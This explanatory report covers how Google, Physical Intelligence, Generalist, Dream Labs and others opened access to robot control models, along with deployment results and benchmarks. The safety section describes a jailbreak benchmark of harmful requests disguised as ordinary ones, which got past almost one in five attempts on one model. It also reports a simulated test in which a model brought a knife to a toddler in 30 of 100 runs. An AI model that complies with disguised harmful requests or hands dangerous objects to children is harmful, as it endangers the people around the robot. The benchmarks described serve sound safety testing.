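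Google's waitlist was open by June 8, 2025. In a copy of its *Gemini Robotics* page from that day, Google DeepMind invites anyone interested in testing the models to "share a few details". The page covers the first versions of the models, which Google built on Gemini 2.0. Later that month, Graesser and Xia invited developers to join a waitlist specifically for the embodied reasoning model.

| Date | Embodied reasoning model | VLA |
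| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Gemini Robotics-ER: trusted testers | Gemini Robotics: Apptronik the only named partner |
| June 2025 | No new version | Gemini Robotics On-Device: trusted testers |
| September 2025 | ER 1.5: open to developers | Gemini Robotics 1.5: selected partners |
| April 2026 | ER 1.6: open to developers | No new version |
| July 2026 | ER 2: open to developers | Gemini Robotics 2 and On-Device 2: early-access partners |
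| November 2026 | No new version | Gemini Robotics 2.5: robotics partners |

The embodied reasoning model spent about six months with trusted testers before Google opened it. Google has now kept the VLA restricted for more than 20 months. (Some access to ER 2 is restricted too. Google Cloud's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* tells companies that want it on Google's enterprise platform to request early access.)

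#### On-Device, the version that customers can adapt

Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics On-Device, a smaller VLA that runs on the robot without a network connection, on June 24, 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to Parada's *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*, it was also the first VLA that Google let outside developers fine-tune. Google offered testers a software kit for trying the model in a simulator and adapting it to a new task with as few as 50 to 100 demonstrations. Developers had to join the trusted tester program to get the model or the kit.

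Google trained On-Device only on data from ALOHA, a two-armed research robot, then adapted it to a pair of industrial-style Franka arms and to Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo. Its successor, On-Device 2, adapts more easily. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that the new model can learn to control an unfamiliar two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

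It may still control the robot poorly. The website gmagazine reproduces figures from Google's model card for two robots that the model first encountered late in its training. In a test of how performance grew with more data, On-Device 2's success rate rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on the SO101, a cheap hobby arm, and from 24.4% to 75.6% on a robot from Dexmate. The first On-Device model reached only 6.7% and 33.3%. The improvement is large, but the SO101 still failed almost half the time, so it needs a lot more work. According to the model card, On-Device 2 also has trouble with tasks unlike its training data and with robots that have many joints.

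#### After October 13

Google released a new VLA four weeks after the startups opened their waitlists, but didn't open access. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on November 10, 2026, and called it its most capable VLA. The model is available to Google's robotics partners, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). On December 1, the product page still had the same waitlist invitation as in June 2025.

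凤凰网 also reports Google's results from more than 200 real-world tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. Depending on the type of task, the success rate was 30% to 100% higher than with an earlier baseline, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. These are relative gains, so a developer can't tell from them how often the robot succeeds. A 100% increase could mean going from 45% to 90%, or from 10% to 20%.

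### Who has got in?

Google named its first four testers in March 2025, on the day it introduced the models, so the companies must have arranged their access privately. The testers were Agile Robots, Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and Enchanted Tools. All four make robots, and they received the embodied reasoning model.

At least two of the four later became partners. In March 2026, Agile Robots announced that it would integrate Gemini Robotics models into its products, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that quotes the company's press release. Agile Robots has installed more than 20,000 robotics systems. That July, Parada thanked Agile Robots, Boston Dynamics and Apptronik as partners. Mercedes-Benz has also tried Gemini Robotics 2.5 on its production lines, using Apptronik's humanoids.

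The only public count of testers comes from Briefly's *DeepMind Release Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 for Embodied Reasoning*, a repost of a news article about the September 2025 release. It reports that more than 60 testers were working with "the system", which could mean the VLA, the embodied reasoning model or both. It doesn't say how many of them came from the waitlist.

The companies Google has named are robot makers and one large car company. Small developers may still have a chance, because Google may simply prefer to publicize famous partners. But no public example has turned up of a developer who joined the waitlist and then received the VLA. Google hasn't published the queue length, selection criteria or expected waiting time.

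### Google's reasons for limiting access

Parada wrote in June 2025 that Google was "initially" releasing On-Device to a select group to learn more about how people used it and how safe it was, and to gather feedback. Google hasn't explained as directly why it limits access to the larger VLA, though the same reason would make sense.

Safety is a more serious problem with a VLA on its own. In Google's full system, a reasoning model first checks whether a request is safe. The VLA then produces the movements, and a low-level controller limits how hard and how fast the arm can move. On-Device is only the VLA, as *Google's new robotics AI can run without the cloud* points out, so testers have to build the other protections. Google recommends connecting the model to its Live API, which screens requests, and adding a controller for the critical physical checks.

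Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* also warns that Google hasn't tested its models on every make or model of robot, and that applicants are responsible for using the models safely. The page says the models can stop work when a person enters the robot's area, but that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

These are good reasons to start with a small group. They explain less convincingly why the VLA is still restricted after 20 months, since Google hasn't said what it has learned from testers or what would have to change before a wider release. Supporting hundreds of unfamiliar robots would also be expensive, which may matter as much to Google as safety does, but that is a guess.

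#### What the ASIMOV benchmark measures

Google's best-known safety tests for robot models are named ASIMOV after the science fiction writer whose Three Laws of Robotics inspired some of Google's earlier work. They measure semantic safety, which is a model's ability to recognize when an action would be dangerous in a particular situation. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues give the example of handing a hot cup of coffee to a child. A collision-avoidance system wouldn't prevent this, because the arm doesn't hit anything. Recognizing the danger requires knowledge that hot coffee burns and that children spill things.

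Google released the first ASIMOV dataset in March 2025 and a version with videos that September. It has since added two more tests:

- ASIMOV-Agentic, from July 2026, covers models that direct other software. It measures whether the embodied reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, recognizes that a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure.
- ASIMOV-Jailbreak, from November 2026, has hundreds of harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones. Gemini 4 Argon, a newer Gemini model, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2.

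The 82% matters because ER 2 is the robotics model that any developer can use. Almost one in five of the disguised requests worked on it. A developer who lets the public talk to a robot would therefore need other protections, such as a fixed list of permitted actions.

The published ASIMOV scores are for models that reason about a scene, and the 99.5% is not Gemini Robotics 2.5's score. A VLA could receive a safe instruction to put a glass on a shelf and still break the glass by gripping it too hard. ASIMOV results are therefore useful evidence about the model Google has opened, but they don't help much in judging whether the VLA is ready for wider release.

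### How the three waitlists compare

| | Google's VLA | Physical Intelligence | Generalist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waitlist open since | June 8, 2025, or earlier | October 13, 2026 | October 13, 2026 |
| Number of people waiting | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Known users | More than 60 testers, but unclear of which model | 14 named companies with early API access | Selected partners, number not found |
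| Admissions from the waitlist | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Ways of adapting the model | Fine-tuning On-Device with Google's software kit | Fine-tuning through the API | Prompting and fine-tuning in research; API tools not found |
| Where the model runs | On the robot for On-Device; presumably on Google's servers for the full VLA | On the company's servers | Not found |

Google's waitlist is the only one of the three known to offer a model that runs on the robot. Physical Intelligence has published the clearest process for customers.

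Physical Intelligence's waitlist may move faster than Google's, because a process that customers can follow by themselves should make it easier to admit many of them. There is no evidence yet that it is faster. Physical Intelligence's early users got access before the waitlist opened, much as Google's first testers did.

The startups' waitlists were also only about seven weeks old in early December 2026. Google's reached that age by late July 2025. Two months later, developers could use its embodied reasoning model without waiting, but those who want the VLA are still on the waitlist.

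## How well do these models do customers' work?

Robots using Physical Intelligence's models have packed real orders in warehouses and folded real laundry in a laundromat, with people ready to step in remotely. The partners who run those robots have published some measurements. No results from a named customer's site have turned up for Generalist.

### A laundromat and a warehouse

In February 2026, Physical Intelligence published accounts by two partners, Weave and Ultra, of robots running π0.6, the predecessor of π0.7.

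Weave's robots fold laundry for businesses in the San Francisco Bay Area, including long-sleeved shirts, shorts and pants in many sizes and fabrics. If a robot isn't producing a presentable fold, one of Weave's remote specialists intervenes. Weave measured the share of total time that the robots worked autonomously. It also counted interventions per load and the number of times a robot missed a grasp at least twice in a row. A single miss doesn't count, which is reasonable because the robot can try again.

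Ultra's robots package online orders, a job with many kinds of items and soft packaging that changes shape. One video, filmed in a continuous shot, shows a full shift at a customer's site at 96.4% autonomy. If Ultra calculates autonomy as Weave does, a person would have helped for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. That could mean 17 problems of a minute each or more than 50 of 20 seconds each, and the more frequent, shorter problems would be much more tiring for the person on call.

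Most of the other results appear in charts without printed values. People sometimes quote 92% autonomy for Weave and 165 items packed an hour (about one every 22 seconds) for Ultra, but these figures are probably estimates from the height of the bars. Ultra doesn't say whether its hourly count includes items a person helped to pack, or how fast a person would pack at the same station.

Both partners got better results when Physical Intelligence used their data in pretraining as well as in fine-tuning. For Weave, this cut repeated missed grasps by 42% and interventions by 50%. The interventions chart's scale goes up to 20 per load, so the robot probably still needed help several times per load. Customers of the Pi API can't count on the same gain, because the published workflow covers only fine-tuning.

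Weave and Ultra sell robots, so they have an interest in good results, and Ultra presumably chose a shift that went well for its video. But a shift is a much bigger test than most laboratory comparisons. At 150 items an hour, an eight-hour shift would include 1,200 items, compared with the 30 shirts that the human operators folded in the π0.7 experiment. Ultra's items were also from real orders, so a mistake could annoy a customer.

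No similar figures have appeared for π0.7, or for Almond and the other companies that tried the API on their own.

### Who uses Generalist's models?

Generalist works with customers, but their names are hard to find. According to Sacra, Generalist and the customer first choose a job, such as sorting auto parts into kits or packing electronics. Before the robot goes into production, Generalist recreates the job in its own facility with the customer's parts, adapts the model and tests it against the customer's measure of success.

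The jobs Sacra describes are very similar to the ones in GEN-1's long test runs, so some of those runs may have been practice for a customer's work. Generalist had already tested GEN-0 on tasks it called "partner and customer-inspired". A test with the parts a customer uses is more informative than one with toy blocks, but it leaves out much of what goes wrong at a real site, such as a late delivery or a worker moving the bin.

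Generalist has at least one named hardware partner, Elite Robots, which makes robot arms that work alongside people. Elite Robots (2026) announced in July that Generalist had used its arms to collect data and test models. The press release describes "flawless, zero-intervention performance" over more than 1,800 blocks and 200 boxes, but it attributes those numbers to Generalist's April post on GEN-1, so they are not new evidence.

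According to the release, the arms also average 100,000 hours between failures, or more than 11 years of continuous operation. This figure counts hardware failures, so it doesn't show how often the model controlling an arm makes mistakes such as dropping a box.

### What 99% means at 300 boxes an hour

GEN-1 folded a box in 12.1 seconds. At that speed, it would fold about 300 boxes an hour if the next flat box were always in place. With a 99% success rate, about three of those would fail.

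Suppose the robot keeps its 99% success rate, and somebody or something fixes every failure before the robot continues. The repair times in this table are invented:

| Who fixes the failure | Time lost each time | Finished boxes per hour | Autonomy rate | Human help per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The robot, by refolding the box | 12 seconds | 297 | 100% | None |
| A remote operator | 30 seconds | 293 | 98% | 1.5 minutes |
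| A worker who walks over | 5 minutes | 240 | 80% | 12 minutes |

In the first case, a factory could leave the robot unattended. In the second, one operator could look after dozens of robots, as long as they didn't all get stuck at the same time. In the third, five robots would keep one worker busy full-time, and each would fold a fifth fewer boxes.

The worst failures may be the ones nobody notices at the time. If a robot folds a box badly and the box later bursts open in a delivery van, the robot's autonomy rate is still 100% and its hourly output doesn't drop.

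GEN-1's 99% and the 96.4% for Ultra's robots measure different things, so they don't show which is more reliable. Generalist reports a success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed, while Ultra reports an autonomy rate, which is probably the share of time its robots work without human help. A robot with a 99% success rate could have an autonomy rate above or below 96.4%, as the table shows. Items per hour is a third measure, and it can rise when a robot moves faster, even if it also makes more mistakes.

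The rules for retries matter just as much. Suppose a robot folds 90% of boxes correctly on the first try and gets one more try after each failure. If the second try is equally likely to work, the robot finishes 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99% of the boxes, so one tester could report 90% and another 99% for the same robot, depending on whether they count the retry.

The work also differs. GEN-1 folded the same kind of box repeatedly, while Ultra's robots packed whatever people had ordered. A fair comparison would need both models to do the same job on the same robot, with the same rules about retries and human help. Until someone runs that test, a customer could try both models at its own site and count the correctly finished items and the minutes of human help.

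### Tests by outsiders

Outsiders have tested several π models, largely because anyone can download the older ones. No outside tests of π0.7 or the GEN models have turned up, and the weights of these models aren't public.

The best-known shared test on real robots is RoboArena. Robot tests are hard to standardize because a laboratory in another city can't reproduce the same table, lighting and objects exactly. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) therefore compares models in pairs. An evaluator can choose any task and scene, as long as both models face them. The ranking depends on which model did better in each pair, so evaluators' tasks can differ in difficulty. Evaluators at seven academic institutions ran more than 600 of these paired trials on seven models, all on the same type of robot. The resulting ranking was more accurate than one from a conventional central test.

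RoboArena depends on volunteers, and a team that can choose which trials to complete can tilt the ranking. Some teams signed up to evaluate pairs of models but often left some of the trials unfinished, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a post on It Can Think!, the roboticist Chris Paxton's blog. RoboArena now marks the models that have few trials.

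Paxton compared RoboArena with two simulation leaderboards and found that no model led all three. π0.5 held up surprisingly well against newer models. He thinks this is almost certainly due in part to Physical Intelligence's tens of thousands of hours of high-quality robot data, which many newer competitors don't have.

The original π0 did worse than a variant called π0-FAST on RoboLab, a simulated test from NVIDIA. In one group of tasks, π0 succeeded in 27 of 420 trials (6.4%), while π0-FAST succeeded in 98 (23.3%). NVIDIA reports that RoboLab's ranking of models closely matches RoboArena's, so the simulation seems to be a good guide to which model is better. But it poorly predicts how a model would do for a customer, because the customer would fine-tune it on one job.

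#### RoboCurve's test

RoboCurve is a two-person startup founded in 2026 to test robot models independently. Its founders argue that nobody knows how capable the best models are because laboratories grade their own work, according to Y Combinator's company profile, *Robocurve*. In an early test, the general-purpose language model Claude Fable 5 completed simple tasks with a pair of robot arms and sometimes did better than MolmoAct2, an open vision-language-action model.

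RoboCurve's October 2026 evaluation appears to be the source of the launch figures for Dream-1, a rival robot model from the startup Dream Labs. The published comparison is with Gemini 4 Argon, Google's general-purpose model. In *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子*, 吕 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Dream-1 averaged 59% per task and cost about a sixteenth as much per attempt as Gemini 4 Argon. The article gives no score for a π or GEN model.

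GEN-1.5's 59% for prompting is a success rate on different tasks, so the match is a coincidence. 吕 warns that a score like Dream-1's doesn't measure how often a robot would succeed in a real factory or home, or show that it can work unattended for long periods.

RoboCurve may not be completely independent of Dream Labs either. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) lists RoboCurve among the beta testers whose robots appear in the launch videos. A tester of Dream-1 should disclose that connection, though it doesn't mean the score is wrong.

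#### General-purpose models take the lead

By November, the best scores on many robot tests belonged to language models that weren't built only for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks into one rating. If one model's rating is D points higher than another's, its odds of getting the better score on the same benchmark are

odds = 10^(D/400)

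π0, the best model in the index in October 2024, has a rating of about 1,250. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has 2,051, a lead of about 800 points, so its odds of beating π0 are roughly 100 to 1. Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 rank first and second, ahead of every model designed specifically for robots.

Odds of 100 to 1 mean that Astra almost always does better than a two-year-old model, but they don't measure how reliably it completes tasks. On the real robots in the RoboDojo-RC benchmark, the top language model fully completed just one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Ultra's robots could pack dozens of items in that time, so a warehouse wouldn't switch to a language model yet.

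Playground calculates that if the pace of improvement since September continued for a year, the top model would complete nine in ten of those tasks, in about three minutes and for $12 each. That is a lot to extrapolate from three months of data, and Playground also gives a slower scenario in which the share reaches only about a quarter.

RoboDojo-RC seems to be RoboCurve's version of *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark that tests models in simulation and on real robots. Some of its tasks require precise insertion, where a small error in the path causes failure. Eight others test whether a model can apply familiar skills to new instructions.

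Other outside testers have also focused on language models. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which each model practices a task five times with a simulated humanoid, keeps only its notes and code, and then tries ten new scenes. The company had previewed a test with real robot arms a month earlier. As described, neither test was designed to compare π0.7 with GEN-1.5.

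A higher score also doesn't make a model safe. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) had Claude models control a simulated robot in situations designed to provoke failures. One of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 runs. A benchmark that only checks whether the robot delivered the object might count those runs as successes.

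### What the skeptics say

Skeptics of robot models mostly accept that the demonstrations are real. They doubt that a customer would see the same performance every day.

Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed the evidence on robots in industry, homes and navigation in *Where Autonomy Works*, a paper for the research group Epoch AI. They found that most robot videos are short and heavily edited, and that most demonstrations show a robot fine-tuned for one task in one place. They argue that nobody should assume a skill works with new objects or in new places unless the company explicitly shows that it does.

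A Physical Intelligence robot unlocked a door with a key, but it had probably learned that particular lock, because it turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole and the company didn't show it with any other door. Unlocking the door was one of a set of difficult tasks called the Robot Olympics, on which the company's robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average.

Rivière and Denain estimate from interviews with roboticists that robots picking items in warehouses succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. At 99.9%, a robot picking 300 items an hour would fail about once every three hours and 20 minutes. Warehouse picking succeeded commercially because the task is simple and companies can design the surroundings to suit the robot. Customers may ask the new models to do harder tasks, and hardly anyone has shown a robot doing those as reliably.

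They worry less about slowness. Robots typically take three to ten times as long as a person, but they can work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot working at a third of human speed does almost seven hours of a person's work, and one working at a tenth does only two.

The two startups have partly answered this criticism, though they haven't responded to the skeptics by name. Weave's and Ultra's accounts appeared two weeks after the Epoch review, with continuous footage from customers' sites. Generalist's long filmed runs also answer the complaint about short clips, and both startups have acknowledged that their models do worse on some tasks. The review does report that Physical Intelligence's models have folded laundry and tidied up in homes that were new to them.

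Physical Intelligence also doesn't promise that its model is a finished product. When it opened the API, the company wrote that "real-world robotic applications are not easy" (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). It added that a job such as warehouse automation takes an entire company. That reasonably describes Ultra, which supplies the robots, the software and the people who step in. A warehouse that joined the waitlist on its own would have to supply all three.

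The companies have a weaker answer to the complaint about missing failure data. A customer can tell from an 80% success rate how often the robot failed, but not whether it dropped a sock or broke a plate. O’Shei (2026) argues in *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* that write-ups of laboratory tests often include only the successes, and that recordings of failures would help developers train robots to recover. Physical Intelligence already trains π0.7 on failed attempts, but it hasn't published a full log of failures from a customer's site.

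RoboColosseum, a project with the AI company Hugging Face, plans to offer 10,000 hours of shared tests on more than 100 real robots and publish every attempt, including the failures. To include the startups' newest models, it would need access to them, perhaps through the waitlisted APIs.

Better models also take longer to test. In December, Paxton (2026) quoted the roboticist Jason Ma as saying that "evaluation is the bottleneck", because it takes so long to get a clear result once a model works fairly well. If one robot succeeds 98% of the time and another 99%, a tester needs roughly 2,300 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At one attempt a minute, the two robots would need 77 hours between them, and somebody would have to reset the scene each time. One of Ultra's robots, at 150 items an hour, would make 2,300 attempts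 in about two shifts.

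## Why did companies open their robot models in autumn 2026, and who opened them further?

Customers' robots can make far more attempts than a laboratory's. Physical Intelligence gives a similar main reason for its API, saying that it can't understand the enormous range of real tasks unless it makes its models available for them. It also argues that companies working on jobs such as surgery or construction would face insurmountable problems if each had to solve robot control from scratch.

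When Physical Intelligence released π0's weights in February 2025, it asked users to report problems by email or on the code-sharing site GitHub (Physical Intelligence, 2025). But a developer who downloads a model can fail with it and never tell anyone. With the API, the demonstrations and the working robot's camera images both pass through the company's servers. If its contracts allow staff to look at them, the company could learn about unreported failures.

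Dream Labs, the startup behind Dream-1, gives a similar reason for its own API. It says people won't buy a robot until it is useful, but making it useful takes data that only exists once people use the robot. The company wants to sell a model that can do some tasks on the first day, then improve it with data from robots in use. It expects every robot in a home to provide training data.

Generalist hasn't published a reason for opening its waitlist.

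### Reasons that outsiders infer

Li suggests that companies opened their models because some can now transfer skills between robots. A shared service makes little sense if the provider has to start again for each customer's arm. π0.7 folded shirts on arms for which it had no folding demonstrations, and Physical Intelligence tested its models on many machines before it opened the beta. Both facts support Li's explanation.

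Li also points to computing power. As models grow, they need more of it than a robot can carry, and methods such as real-time chunking make it practical to run them on a distant server. This helps explain why the companies sell hosted models, but it doesn't explain as well why they started in October, since Physical Intelligence had published real-time chunking 16 months earlier.

Competition may have affected the timing, but Physical Intelligence was probably building its API before anyone outside OpenAI knew what GPT-6 Astra could do. OpenAI released Astra, a general-purpose model, on September 3, and within weeks people were using it to control robot arms. Physical Intelligence opened its waitlist only 40 days after that release, by which time 14 companies had already tried the API. The company had also been arguing since February that developers needed a ready-made "intelligence layer".

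### What investors were paying for

Two weeks after the beta opened, Bloomberg reported that Physical Intelligence was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion. Its sources said the company had no revenue yet and that the beta had increased investors' interest, according to Dina. Two existing investors, Avenir and Lux Capital, were in talks to lead the round.

The table combines these figures with earlier rounds from Sacra's profile *Physical Intelligence* and with Generalist's rounds.

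| Company | Date | Amount | Valuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical Intelligence | March 2024 | $70 million | Not found |
| Physical Intelligence | November 2024 | $400 million | $2.4 billion |
| Physical Intelligence | November 2025 | $600 million | $5.6 billion |
| Physical Intelligence | Earlier in 2026 | Not found | $11.5 billion |
| Physical Intelligence | October 2026, in talks | At least $1 billion | About $20 billion |
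| Generalist | June 2026 | $400 million | $2 billion |
| Generalist | August 2026 | About $198 million | Above $2 billion |

The evidence shows that investors liked the API, but not that Physical Intelligence opened it to impress them. Still, a company worth $20 billion will have to find paying customers at some point. Its rival Skild AI, which also sells software for other companies' robots, already has them. Skild reached a valuation of $14 billion in January, and in September it said its revenue was running at more than $100 million a year.

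Generalist was under less immediate pressure. Radical Ventures led its $400 million round in June, and Nvidia and Jeff Bezos's investment firm took part (Dotson, 2026, *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*). The venture firm 8VC led the August round, according to 智东西, which cites the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for the amount. The two rounds raised almost $600 million in about three months, so Generalist probably didn't need revenue from an API that autumn.

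Interest in an API may not turn into steady income either. A Singapore-based robotics entrepreneur told 钛媒体 (*机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？*) that robot makers would pay to test their machines with Physical Intelligence's model, but the businesses buying those machines would find a continuing fee too expensive. He was referring partly to China, where a robot saves less money because wages are lower. Gashero, an engineer in the industry, objected to uploading data because a robot maker's recordings and failed attempts are often its most valuable assets.

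Opening a model also lets customers compare it with others. A researcher who spoke to 钛媒体 wanted to train Physical Intelligence's model and his own on the same data to see how much they differed. Such a comparison would embarrass a company whose model performs well only in its own videos, so opening access is mild evidence that a company is confident in its model.

### Dream-1, an API without a waitlist

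Dream Labs opened its API to everyone on October 19, six days after the two waitlists opened. The company announced $90 million in seed funding the same day. Its founders came from the team behind Nvidia's GR00T robot models. Developers can connect a robot with a few lines of code, and prices start at $3 an hour.

Dream-1 is a world action model. A VLA goes from the camera images and the instruction to a movement. A world action model also predicts how the scene will look as the movement happens. If the robot is folding a towel, the model predicts both the path of the gripper and the video of the corner rising with it. This lets developers use ordinary video in training, because a video of someone lifting a towel shows how cloth behaves even though it contains no motor commands. (π0.7's subgoal images serve a similar purpose, but a separate model generates them.)

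The team's earlier model, DreamZero, could do new tasks on a new robot after training on 30 minutes of data from it. Dream-1 is supposed to need none. According to 吕, it takes images from a camera on the robot's head and one on each wrist, and outputs where each gripper should go and how far it should open. Because these are positions in space instead of joint angles, the same output can apply to arms of different lengths. Software for the particular robot must then calculate the joint angles.

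This design also causes some of the model's limits. The model doesn't plan the path of the whole arm, so the robot's elbow could hit a shelf even when its gripper has a clear route to a cup. It can also fail when a joint reaches its limit or when an arm moves very differently from those in its training data. Dream-1 is for robots with two arms and simple pinching grippers. It doesn't control walking, driving, hands with fingers or a whole humanoid body, so it couldn't operate Actor's wheel loader.

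Within those limits, the company shows the model working on a wide range of machines, including the PR2, a research robot that came out 18 years ago. Beta testers at 12 sites used it for tasks such as pulling out a tissue and folding a box. But the clips are selected, and they play at four or eight times normal speed. At eight times, a box that takes 10 seconds to fold on screen actually took 80. The videos are good evidence that the model can move an unfamiliar robot sensibly, but only weak evidence that it can do so all day. It also averaged just 59% in RoboCurve's test, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

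Dream Labs offers to fine-tune the model on a small number of demonstrations for customers who need better results. According to Li, this helped most, but not all, of the robots in the company's simulated tests follow instructions better. "No demonstrations" therefore fairly describes the first try, but many developers will probably end up recording some.

#### A robot that works eight hours a day

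At $3 an hour, the model costs $24 for an eight-hour shift and $6,000 for a year of 250 shifts. The company says a two-armed setup can cost as little as $2,000, so the model would cost more than the robot after 84 shifts.

The people who help the robot could easily cost more than either. Suppose it makes 30 attempts an hour and succeeds 60% of the time (both numbers are invented). In an eight-hour shift, it would fail 96 of 240 attempts. If each failure takes a worker one minute to fix, and the worker costs $20 an hour, the help costs $32 a day. Halving the failures would save $16 a day, while halving the price of the API would save only $12. A more reliable model at $4 an hour could therefore be cheaper overall.

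### Dexmal's training service

Dexmal, a Chinese company, started selling access to its models before either startup opened a waitlist. On July 9, it introduced a service with hosted models, online training and hosting for customized versions. An upgrade on November 3 added more help with training after a customer's first attempt.

Customers begin with DM0.5, a model that can grasp, push, place and stack objects without further training, according to Li. They record demonstrations and train a first version. If the robot often drifts off course, they add a person's corrections in the next round.

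For failures that keep happening, Dexmal offers RECAP, the method Physical Intelligence developed for π\*0.6. The service trains a second model to estimate how well the task is going in each frame of a recording. It then uses those estimates to train the model that controls the robot, so that model can learn which movements to avoid even from a failed attempt.

Dexmal reports that robots using the service feed more than 1,200 parcels an hour onto a sorting line, with a success rate above 99%. That is about one parcel every three seconds, with up to 12 failures an hour. The company also reports 100% success on some single-step tasks at real sites after training for the specific robot and site. These are the company's own figures, but parcel feeding is useful work, and the speed is impressive.

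### Models to download

Developers who want the most control can still use π0 and π0.5, which Physical Intelligence publishes in a code repository called openpi. In February 2025, the company said that 1 to 20 hours of data had been enough to fine-tune π0 for a variety of tasks. Developers with ALOHA, a two-armed research robot, could also download a version that already folds towels. That version may still need work, because the company found such versions sensitive to a robot's setup and warned that π0 "may or may not work for you".

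Running a downloaded model costs little once the developer has the hardware. A 450-watt graphics card, such as the one that ran π0.5 in Jung and colleagues' test, uses 3.6 kilowatt-hours in an eight-hour shift, which costs 54 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Dream-1 costs $24 for the same shift. But a month of an engineer's time to get the model working would cost more than a year of Dream-1's fees, so running a downloaded model saves money mainly for a company with many robots or an engineer already on staff.

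Open weights also let other companies improve a model. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*, Multiverse Computing made π0.5 about 60% smaller so that it runs on a small robot computer with 8 GB of memory, which wasn't enough for the original. The company reports that its version also scored 30.8% on the MolmoSpaces benchmark, compared with 20.5% for the original. Other companies can't do this with π0.7, because its weights aren't public.

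Another open model may follow. In September, the video-generation company Runway announced Praxis-1, a world action model, and promised to release the weights "in the coming months". On November 10, Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) still described the release as a future plan. For now, selected partners are testing the model, and other companies can ask the robotics team for early access. One partner is Ultra, so even a company that works closely with Physical Intelligence is trying other suppliers.

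Runway hopes to replace scarce robot data with ordinary video. In its tests, a model trained on web video placed objects with an average error of 16.1 cm, compared with 16.0 cm for one trained on video of teleoperated robots. This is encouraging because web video is much easier to get. But an error of 16 cm is far too large for packing eggs, so the result is stronger evidence for the training method than for the finished model.

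### Could a general-purpose model replace them?

All of these companies assume that robots need a model made for robots. GPT-6 Astra has made that less certain. In September, an OpenAI employee connected it to a robot arm that sells for about $150, with a set of paintbrushes, and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) calls the results after five tries "astonishingly good".

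A VLA learns to move from robot demonstrations, whereas Astra had no special robot training and works out each movement from the images and its general knowledge. In a pilot study in *VICTR* (2026), Astra first wrote a program that connects to the robot, sends gripper positions 30 times a second and stops the arm if something is unsafe. It then looked at images from three cameras and chose how to move each gripper. The researchers found that Astra always identified the right objects and made purposeful progress even without a demonstration, but that models trained for robots were still better at the physical movement.

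#### Speed

Astra has to stop for seconds at a time to compute its next movement, whereas π0.5 can produce a whole chunk of movements in about a tenth of a second. The delay matters little when the robot is painting, because the canvas doesn't move.

Astra was too slow, however, to balance a humanoid in real time. The robot maker Galbot tested it on a simulated humanoid for *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). A 30-second run took 250 calls to the model, which averaged 39.86 seconds each, so the team had to pause the simulation for a total of about 2 hours and 46 minutes, which isn't possible with a real robot.

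The time also costs money. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) reports that each attempt with a two-armed robot cost about $5. At that price, the 240 attempts in the earlier example would cost $1,200 a day instead of $24, though Astra might not be able to complete them in one shift. But on a test of picking out the right object, Astra succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 30% for conventional robot software.

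#### Contact

Seeing where an object should go is easier than fitting it into place. Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). A puzzle piece a few millimeters off catches on the slot's edge, and the robot has to feel or see this and adjust. Galbot's team likewise found that Astra struggled to coordinate the fingers of a robot hand around an object.

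This weakness is shrinking quickly. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 real two-armed tasks, 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later, as 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Playground also found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August, but the leading model's odds of doing better on them then rose 21-fold in three months. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) is among the studies testing whether touch sensors help.

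Roboticists disagree about whether models like Astra will replace robot models. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model could become very good at both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will replace them, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on a robot. A robot would still need a smaller model for when the connection fails. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), an early evaluation of Astra, says previous work of this kind showed that direct control is feasible, but not that it can replace robot models in general.

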